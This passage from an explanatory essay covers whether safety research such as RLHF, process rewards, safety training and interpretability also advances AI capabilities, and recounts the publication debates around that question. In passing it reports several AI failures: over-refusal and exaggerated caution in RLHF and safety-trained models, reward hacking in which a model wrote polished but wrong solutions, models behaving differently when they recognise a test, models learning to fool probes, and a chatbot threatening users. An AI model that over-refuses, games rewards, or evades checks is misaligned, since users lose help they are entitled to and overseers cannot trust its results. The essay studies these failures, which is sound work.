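A year later, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before and after RLHF. Its average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Some individual scores changed more, rising from 57.5% to 67.5% on the mathematics part of an American graduate-school entrance test and falling from 91.4% to 86.2% on the mathematics part of the SAT. Still, if RLHF had taught GPT-4 much that was new, the average would probably have changed more. Multiple-choice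 exams are a good test of this because a base model can take them without being good at following instructions.

### When the alignment tax became a bonus

Bai and colleagues found that the alignment tax depended on the size of the model. They trained models of several sizes with RLHF and tested their general knowledge, common sense and reading. Small models got much worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it contained some. Askell, Bai and colleagues had already reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that milder alignment techniques did not harm large models.

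The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the large models may have done better simply because it suited them. Still, the results suggest that researchers who test a safety method only on small models may overestimate how much it reduces capability.

The large models' bonus also seems to come from easier access to abilities they already had. Examples in a prompt show a model what kind of answer someone wants, and RLHF seems to have had the same effect, since it added nothing when the prompt already included examples. A programming test gave similar results. RLHF made the larger models better at writing code, even though the feedback contained hardly any code, but Bai and colleagues called the gains modest and found that adding a few code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better.

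"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) leaves open whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or focuses it on a subset of what it already does. The paper argues more confidently that the training has commercial value, because aligned models are easier to use and deploy, which leaves little reason to release a model without it.

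That depended on balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in training. Earlier in the project, many of the models had learned to respond to any slightly sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing scores well on harmlessness and is easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of requests for help.

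### Rewarding each step

The best-known claim that safety work improves performance came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which compared two kinds of reward model for mathematics. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution and learns from whether the final answer was right, while a process reward model scores every step.

To train the process model, people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The model then estimated the probability that each step of a new solution was correct, and the solution's score was the product of those probabilities. If a solution has four steps and the model gives each a 95% chance of being correct, the score is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If it gives one step only a 10% chance, the score drops to about 0.09.

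Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. When the process model picked, the system solved 78.2% of 500 problems from a standard test of competition mathematics. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% when the outcome model picked and 61.3% when the system used the most common answer.

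The researchers did not train GPT-4 on these rewards. It wrote the same solutions whichever reward model chose among them, so the result is evidence of easier access to an existing ability, not of a new one. GPT-4 solved some of the problems only a few per cent of the time. If it solved a problem in 2% of attempts, then 1,860 attempts, the most the researchers used, would contain about 37 correct solutions, and the reward model had to select one of them.

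Lightman and colleagues described the result as a "negative alignment tax". They argued that process rewards are safer because people have approved every step, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes may learn to reach them in ways nobody wants. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the work, limited the claim to mathematics. In a LessWrong post with the same title, a forum member objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities and didn't apply the method to safety. This seems right. A negative alignment tax requires gains in both performance and safety, but Lightman and colleagues measured only the gain in performance. Their case for the gain in safety was an argument about how the method would work elsewhere.

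### What reward models do now

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, have changed what reward models are for. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a computer can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks, for example by comparing a numerical answer with the known one. Reinforcement learning that uses these checks became central to reasoning systems from 2024 onwards, and it doesn't need a model of what people prefer.

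Developers still use reward models where an automatic check isn't possible or doesn't provide enough information. A mathematical proof, for instance, has no final number to compare with a known answer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs and used its assessments to train another to write proofs. A further check caught cases where the first model reported faults that didn't exist. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computing power to check them and used the results to improve the first model. The system did very well on competition mathematics, and the reward model was a tool for building that capability.

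Researchers have also found ways to give step-by-step rewards without human labels, which are expensive to collect for every step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one called Math-Shepherd. It takes a partly finished solution, has a model complete it several times, and scores the latest step by the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. Researchers also train agents this way, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome.

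These methods keep the performance benefit of step-by-step rewards but lose much of the original safety argument for them. A person who approved a step was also judging whether it was reasonable. A score based on success measures only whether the step tends to lead to the right result, so it could reward a bad step that works.

Training on step scores can also raise the scores without making the model more accurate. In an experiment in *VeriGate* (2026), researchers used a process reward model as the only source of reward. The scores rose rapidly while the number of correct answers barely changed, because the model had learned to write neat, structured solutions that scored well but contained basic errors. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. *VeriGate* instead relies on checking the final answer and uses step scores only when that check provides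 no training signal, such as when every attempt at a problem fails and there is no better attempt to learn from. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) identifies the same weakness in step scores for agents and adds that a number alone doesn't show an agent how to correct its reasoning.

Fixing reward hacking makes a model both more trustworthy and better at its tasks, so a company that shares such a fix may be helping a rival improve its product.

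### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Researchers have studied this mostly in models trained on automatically checked answers, so the evidence applies to RLHF only indirectly. However, the third step of RLHF uses the same kind of training with a different source of reward.

The usual way to test whether training creates new abilities is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. With 100 attempts, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once, so it already had the ability. If training creates new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original when both get many attempts.

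Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when both had hundreds of attempts. All the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the originals, and training had made some correct ones so rare that they no longer appeared.

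Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models that their developers had started from, giving each eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. He divided the change in each score into three parts:

- "finishing", which is reaching an answer before the limit on length
- "reliability", which is being right more often among the answers it finishes
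- "reach", which is solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus problems where the reverse happened.

When the limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the trained models had gained most from finishing, the original models closed most of the gap when Yang raised the limit. When the limit was already high enough for the original models, the gain was mainly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% held up when he had the models try again or read the solutions.

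Other researchers have reported larger effects. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model partway through its original training improved its results whether it had one attempt at a problem or 32, and left its abilities outside mathematics essentially unchanged. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yue and colleagues, whose original models did better than the ones trained with reinforcement learning only when given far more than 32 attempts.

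*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training might get stuck. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no correct reasoning to reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems that are beyond it. The paper proposes training in stages with guidance from a teacher, and reports that this can take a model past its original limits. But the developers of two of Yang's 20 models had also supplied hints, and those two models' reach was at most 1.8 points.

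Reinforcement learning can probably create new abilities, but in most models researchers have measured, it mainly improved access to existing ones. The largest of Yang's models had 32 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading companies' unreleased base models.

The distinction between giving a model new abilities and making its existing ones easier to use matters less to a company worried about its rivals. A customer who asks a question once will pay more for a model that is right 60% of the time than for one that is right 5% of the time, even if the second could eventually have found the answer. A company therefore has reason to keep a training method secret even if it only makes existing abilities easier to use. It is harder to say whether RLHF also sped up AI as a whole, because that depends on what developers would have done without it.

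### When safety training makes models worse at reasoning

Reinforcement learning was improving models' reasoning, but *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests could undo much of the improvement. The researchers trained s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version, the refusals followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while in the other, called SafeChain, the model reasoned at length before refusing. They measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

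| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Learning to reason had made the model much more likely to answer harmful questions. Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. On another model, from DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the science test score by only 1 point but reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

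Huang and colleagues trained the model to imitate fixed answers instead of using RLHF, so there was no reward model and no penalty when the model drifted from its starting point. Training on a thousand near-identical short refusals may also have taught it to stop reasoning. The result therefore shows how much crude safety training can reduce capability, without establishing how much of that loss careful training could avoid. But RLHF can reduce capability too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which it reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy in that research, but a slight loss remained.

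*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several newer attempts to lower the tax, such as freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues published one of the most successful attempts in *SAVeR²* (November 2026). They define the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which another AI model scores whether the reasoning recognises a harmful request, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

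To protect reasoning, the method calculates two changes to the model's parameters at each training step, one that would improve safety and one that would improve reasoning. When they conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, in a model with only two parameters, the reasoning change might raise the first by 1, while the safety change lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2. The method would remove the decrease to the first parameter, so the safety change would only raise the second by 2.

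Sun and colleagues tested this on three smaller models that DeepSeek had released. Each score is an average over several tests, with 100 as the maximum.

| Model size | Safety, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

They also trained DeepSeek's full 671-billion-parameter model. It became much better at recognising risks in its reasoning, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss of capability from safety training had nearly disappeared. Two of the smaller models even gained slightly, but the method trains on mathematics and coding problems at the same time, which could account for the gains, so they don't show that safety training improved the models' reasoning.

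Averages like these also leave out refusals of harmless requests, which customers would notice. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of the time. After safety training it refused 48%, which Sun and colleagues reduced to 22% by adding harmless requests to the training. A model that refuses about one in five of these requests could lose customers to a rival even if its reasoning scores were perfect.

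A company that learned how to remove the remaining refusals while keeping its model safe would have a better product than its competitors. Knowing how to make a model safe without making it much less useful is therefore capability know-how as well as safety knowledge. Sun and colleagues published their method even though one of them works for Alibaba, which develops its own AI models.

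## Does interpretability research help build stronger models?

An engineer who learns from interpretability research why a model fails can fix the cause instead of trying changes until one works. The fix might be to the model's architecture (the way its computations fit together), its training data, or the rewards used in training. Researchers have tried all three. The gains in raw ability have been small so far, but some newer methods make models more reliable or cheaper to train, which matters to any company that sells them.

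### Induction heads and H3

The best-documented case began with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an Anthropic paper about how language models learn from the text in front of them. Most language models are transformers, which look back at earlier words using many small units called attention heads. The researchers found that some of these, which they named induction heads, follow a simple rule: if B came after A earlier in the text, and A appears again, predict B. If a text has already said "The cat sat on the mat" and "The cat" appears again, these heads promote "sat on the mat". The researchers argued that induction heads also play a major role in learning from context more generally, such as picking up a task from a few examples.

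Later evidence supports the part about repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off every induction head in three small models while they predicted artificial sequences. The two smallest models then did no better than chance. The third, with 3 billion parameters, got much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

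Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the amount grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a running memory from word to word, so their computation grows much more slowly, but they were worse at predicting text. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction head test, based on Anthropic's work, a special symbol appears twice, and the model has to recall what came after it the first time. In associative recall, which dates from 2016, the model has to give the value that goes with a key, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2.

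| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the two older state space models, Gated State Spaces and S4D, were bad at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing words from different parts of a text. They designed the H3 layer to do both. In the associative recall example, one component keeps track of recent symbols. When it detects an "a", it lets the next symbol, 2, through to a second component, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the layer outputs the 2.

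The new layer also helped with ordinary text, closing most of the gap between the older state space models and a transformer. Researchers measure this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The older models scored 24.0 and 24.9, H3 scored 21.0 and the transformer scored 20.6.

### How much did the safety research contribute?

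Anthropic's work gave the H3 designers a test that clearly exposed the weakness. Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing on this test but scored 78% on the older one. The work also gave the designers a reason to think the weakness mattered for real language. However, Anthropic's researchers didn't design the H3 layer, and the older test had also shown a gap, so another team might have reached the same diagnosis without Anthropic's work.

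The paper's most striking result depended even less on the diagnosis. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, one point better than the transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so 0.8 points of the improvement didn't require H3.

Ordinary methods also produced larger gains. When Fu and colleagues increased their hybrid from 125 million to 355 million parameters, its perplexity on the same kind of text fell from 20.9 to 15.9, a drop five times as large as its advantage over the transformer. A bigger model takes more computation to run, though, whereas a better architecture can improve a model without making it bigger. The paper also introduced a faster way to run state space models on existing chips. This was hardware engineering unrelated to induction heads, and it was twice as fast as an earlier method on a test of long sequences.

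### Should researchers publish?

By 2023 some AI safety researchers worried that there would be more cases like H3. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) considered three ways that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a model, could increase capabilities. Making a model easier to understand might directly make it more capable, but they knew of no example. A finding might inspire capability research, and they knew of two papers whose authors confirmed that the induction heads work had been a core motivation. Finally, interpretability tools might speed up everyday development by letting engineers check whether a model had learned a particular concept.

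They found this short record only mildly reassuring. Better interpretability tools would probably be more useful for both safety and capability, so the lack of capability gains might only mean the tools were still poor. They recommended showing potentially dangerous work to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. Fundamental insights into how networks work would need the most caution, while methods for detecting a concept, or finding one more circuit, would need little.

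Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, supported interpretability research. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he expected that a field successful enough to matter would find serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. He thought researchers would have to keep their work private before then, although secrecy would slow the field's growth. He suggested a network across organisations whose members would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He also thought it was much more urgent to stop publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

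Contributors to Hobbhahn and Chan's post mainly disagreed about whether anyone could learn to control a model without also learning to build a better one. One thought alignment required understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anybody who could do that could probably also design far better models. Stephen Casper, another contributor, pointed out that most techniques for making networks more interpretable made them perform worse. He added that RLHF was already changing the world, so people should ask the same question about it.

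Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, agreed that a deep understanding would help both safety and capability, but thought it would be far better on balance than most capability work. He thought researchers' choice of project mattered more than whether they published it. He predicted that combining interpretability with RLHF would easily improve both capabilities and alignment, but still wanted people to try it.

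A reader who replied to Soares made the best case against secrecy. If the field advances through one big insight, a small group can keep it private without losing much. But software tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain and fix things, so keeping them private would sacrifice much of that improvement. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let every developer look inside their models. Another reader expected interpretability to become more useful to developers as models grew too expensive for trial and error.

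### The ambitious version stalled

Nobody has yet reached the depth of understanding that worried people most in 2023, so the argument that it would also produce much stronger models is untested. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Google DeepMind's team said it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now picks practical safety problems, tries the simplest methods first and measures whether they work. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

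Partial understanding of models has been useful in safety checks. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which makes a good result less reassuring. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where a simple method called steering worked better than complex ones. Steering strengthens or weakens a concept by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. A check like this makes a test more informative without improving the product, so a company could probably describe it to rivals without losing much of its competitive advantage.

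Other studies of models' internals have improved performance. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that years of work on attention led to "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that work concerned attention sinks, words that attract much more attention than their meaning seems to justify. He concedes that much of the work may have been ad hoc analysis guided by intuition. It is good evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that safety teams' publications help.

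Interpretability can also have commercial value without improving performance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that the law requires some decisions to be explainable, which is a problem for models whose decisions nobody can explain. A company that learned to explain its model's decisions could sell to new customers even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

### Rewards from inside the model

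Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, has tried the combination with reinforcement learning that Nanda had in mind. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted to stop a model from making up facts. Checking every claim with a web search is slow and expensive, but a model's internal activity often contains clues that a claim is false. They used those clues to train Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google:

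1. Another AI model, with access to web search, labelled factual claims in Gemma's answers as supported or made up.
2. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict these labels.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring kinds more likely.

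The complete system cut made-up claims by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model on its own. Another 13 points came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from inserting them while the model was still writing, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The original model, without any reinforcement learning, made 31% fewer such claims when it had the same probes and inserted its own corrections. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes and corrections alongside the model.

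The trained model made almost as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests changed by between −2 and +1 points. By comparison, the reasoning training described earlier raised the s1.1 model's average by almost 23 points, although on different tests. Prasad and colleagues made Gemma more reliable without making it noticeably more capable at other tasks.

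A rival might care more about the cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated $344,064 for using the AI model with web search. The approach could in principle work for other qualities that are expensive to check. A cheaper training method is capability know-how even if it is first used to make a model more truthful.

Hobbhahn and Chan warned that publishing tests for deception might lead developers to train against them, leaving models that pass the tests but are still deceptive in other ways. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that a model trained against a probe may learn to fool it. In the experiment with Gemma, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't raise its score just by rearranging its internal activity. The probes still worked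 on the trained model. Goodfire also suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and keeping another for the final safety check, but says this is still hypothetical.

The same essay predicts that using interpretability to guide training will give "a dramatically better return to scale". Goodfire hasn't measured such a return, and it has a commercial interest in the prediction. Investors seem to find the prediction plausible. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

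### Debugging the training data

Developers can also use interpretability to inspect training data before they train on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), another Goodfire study, examined Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, had used Dolci to train its Olmo 3 models.

The researchers ran both answers in each pair through a model. A tool called a sparse autoencoder split the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers expected training to strengthen the features that appeared more often in the preferred answers. After training, these predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different groups of features had changed. Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of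 request accounted for only 58%.

The analysis found several faults in Dolci. Some preferred answers complied with harmful requests framed as fiction, and training on Dolci made models more likely to comply. It also taught them to praise people who asked nonsensical physics questions and to supply links to sensitive resources, almost none of which existed. One group of examples rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a pattern developers would be unlikely to test for.

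To correct a fault, the researchers could change the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score.

The concept score measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In a made-up example, an answer that complies with a harmful request gets a reward of 2.0 and a refusal gets 1.5. If the compliant answer has a concept score of 1, the refusal has a score of 0 and λ is 0.8, the penalty lowers the compliant answer's reward to 1.2, so training now favours the refusal.

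Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this method was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests. The models' gains in accuracy came from ordinary training on Dolci, and interpretability made it possible to keep much of those gains without weakening the safeguards. Bhalla and colleagues had less success with four narrower faults, where only the drop in invented links was large enough to rule out chance.

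The same formula strengthens a behaviour if the sign of the correction is reversed. The researchers used this to make a model more playful, though its performance fell slightly when they pushed the change far. A company could use it to give a chatbot a personality that customers like.

### One model's flaws and a general method

Knowing the faults in Dolci mainly helps people who train on Dolci. A company with private data would learn only what to look for, such as harmful requests disguised as fiction. This could save it some work, as a list of near misses could for a self-driving car company, but it would still have to find and fix its own bad examples. It would probably end up with better safeguards without making its model much stronger. Ai2 (2026) publicised the faults in its dataset and explained that Goodfire could trace them to individual examples because the data, training recipes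 and intermediate versions of the model were public.

The method for finding such faults is more useful to a rival, because any developer can apply it to any preference dataset to shape whichever behaviours it wants. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company is building the method into Silico, its platform for developers, and has also described the method in a public paper. A rival could copy the basic idea from the paper, but would still need people who could build the tools and make them work on its own models.

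## Can research be classed as safety work by the balance of progress it brings?

RLHF and interpretability research have both produced methods that serve safety and capability at once, so asking whether a project is pure safety work is often unproductive. Some researchers instead ask whether it advances safety more than capability. If that question had clear answers, a company could use them to decide which findings to publish despite the possible benefit to rivals.

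### From nanotechnology to AI

Differential progress means advancing safety faster than the capabilities that create the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an early version in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. He considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* explains that he offered his approach as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole.

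In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers and people would have to face its own dangers eventually.

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from technologies to intellectual progress in general. The wiki article *Differential intellectual progress* gives the main reason for applying it to AI. Building an unsafe advanced AI takes only capability research, while building a safe one also takes a theory of how to make it safe. Capability progress therefore adds to the risk unless safety progress accompanies it.

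In *Differential technology development*, written for governments and research funders, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) pointed out that society already takes a similar approach to climate change, favouring low-emission technologies over the ones they replace. Doing the same elsewhere requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change when it arrives. They found that both are sometimes possible.

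### A test for a single project

Vaccines and bioweapons are easy to tell apart, but a new way to train a language model may be a bit of both. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, turned differential progress into a test for individual research projects. They worried that a method could raise a safety score just by making a model more intelligent, which might make it safer in some ways and more dangerous in others. They called the gain in general capability a capabilities externality. Their test has two steps:

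1. Measure how much the method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attempts to trick the model.
2. Measure how much it changes scores that track general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or points won in Atari games.

The researcher then checks whether the balance between safety and capability has improved. Hendrycks and Mazeika also described this as improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". More cautious researchers can require a method to improve safety while leaving general capability roughly unchanged.

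Judging research by this balance can split up a goal that sounds like pure safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (having the right confidence in each answer) and honesty. Greater accuracy is a gain in general capability, so they advised safety researchers to work on the other two. They had a similar doubt about RLHF. People prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across tasks such as answering questions and writing code can make a model more capable overall.

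### The ratio and the gap can disagree

"Improving the balance" could mean raising the ratio of safety to capability or narrowing the gap between them. To illustrate, we can compare three possible projects, assuming safety stands at 10 and capability at 100.

| Project | Safety ÷ capability | Capability − safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.100 | 90 |
| Adds 2 to safety, 0 to capability | 0.120 | 88 |
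| Adds 2 to safety, 5 to capability | 0.114 | 93 |
| Adds 1 to safety, 9 to capability | 0.101 | 98 |

The project that adds 2 units of safety and 5 of capability raises the ratio of safety to capability but widens the gap between them. To raise the ratio, a project has to add more than 1 unit of safety for every 10 of capability, the starting proportion. To narrow the gap, it has to add more safety than capability. Any project between those two thresholds counts as safety work by the ratio but not by the gap.

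The ratio test is also easiest to pass when safety is furthest behind. The last project passes even though it adds nine times as much capability as safety. If safety had started at 50, the same project would have lowered the ratio.

The better measure depends on how safety research reduces danger. If every new ability needs its own safeguard, the gap is the better measure because it counts the abilities without a safeguard. If one safeguard can cover many abilities, the ratio may be more informative.

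Real projects aren't scored in a common unit, so the difference between a model's honesty and its mathematical skill, for example, has no obvious meaning. The ratio of safety to capability avoids that problem but still depends on the choice of scale. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability in "nines" (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three) because each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Suppose a method raises the share of requests a model handles safely from 99% to 99.9%, and its score on a capability test from 60 to 63. The ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.59 if safety is measured as a percentage, but rises from 0.033 to 0.048 if it is measured in nines.

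The stricter standard avoids these disagreements, since a project that improves safety without changing capability rates well on any scale. But it gives no way to rank the many projects that change both.

### What the scores leave out

Before-and-after scores measure a method's effect on a model, but a project's effect on the world also depends on what would have happened without it. Take the project that adds 2 to safety and 5 to capability, and suppose other researchers would have made the capability gain a month later and the safety gain two years later. The project then gave the world 5 extra units of capability for one month and 2 extra units of safety for 24 months. If the delays were reversed, the same method with the same scores would have given the world the extra capability for 24 months and the extra safety for one.

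Hendrycks and Mazeika partly account for this by asking that research improve safety more than ordinary progress would have, since some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. But their two measurements don't show how soon someone else would have made the same capability gain.

Who uses the result also matters. Other companies can get the capability gain from a published method without using it for safety. For example, researchers later adapted step-by-step rewards to work without the human approval that was supposed to make them safer.

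Some AI companies use this point to argue for racing. They say their motives are good, so it is better if they develop advanced AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that a company could reliably keep a large lead over the rest of the field. Even if it could, they thought spending more on safety research might reduce the risk more than racing would.

Finally, the value of a gain can depend on when it comes. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A safety method that arrives after developers have settled a system's design may be too expensive or impossible to add.

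### Did RLHF speed up AI too much?

RLHF is a good test case because people who care about AI safety have argued about it in detail. It also exposes a weakness in the second step of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score, so on that measure it seems to have almost no capability externality. Critics of RLHF care more about its commercial effect, because it let OpenAI offer customers a small model they preferred to one over 100 times larger.

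Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 backflip paper, defended his work on RLHF in early 2023. He argued that safety researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can study harder problems, and that more ambitious methods such as debate would reuse the same ingredients. He also argued that because safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, any capability gains they made by accident would be a small part of the total.

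Christiano didn't think RLHF was very important to AI companies' profits at that point. He said that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would develop it. His wild guess, as he described it, was that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

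He also thought that holding RLHF back would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated AI's abilities for longer, and progress would then have been faster and more abrupt once they found out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT's success had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He doubted that others had been about to develop RLHF, since the only other lab he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

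Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, was built for conversation and ran on a much better model than the original GPT-3. He thought training on good example conversations would have had a similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so his figure was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have let OpenAI delay advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building advanced AI and that more companies would join the race. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF.

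### What later events can settle

The first new evidence came within weeks, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became notorious for threatening its users. Habryka took its behavior as a sign of what happens when a company uses the next best method instead of RLHF. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another forum member thought Microsoft had done the training badly, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

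Events since then have tended to support Habryka's view of RLHF's commercial importance. All the leading AI companies now use RLHF, which would be surprising if imitating good answers worked nearly as well with little extra effort. It is still hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF rather than from the better model or the free chat window.

Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF also looks stronger now, because companies have since had obvious commercial reasons to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning and evidently didn't need a safety motive to use it on language models. However, they already had tools and experience from RLHF by then, so this is weaker evidence of what they would have done if safety researchers had never started.

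Even if somebody else would have developed RLHF without Christiano, it matters how much later they would have done it. One of his critics argued that if others would have done the work anyway, his work made no difference, good or bad. Christiano answered that most achievements in science and engineering consist of making things happen sooner. But making RLHF happen sooner brings forward its harms as well as its benefits. If he brought it forward by a year, safety researchers had an extra year to study it, but companies also had an extra year to sell it.

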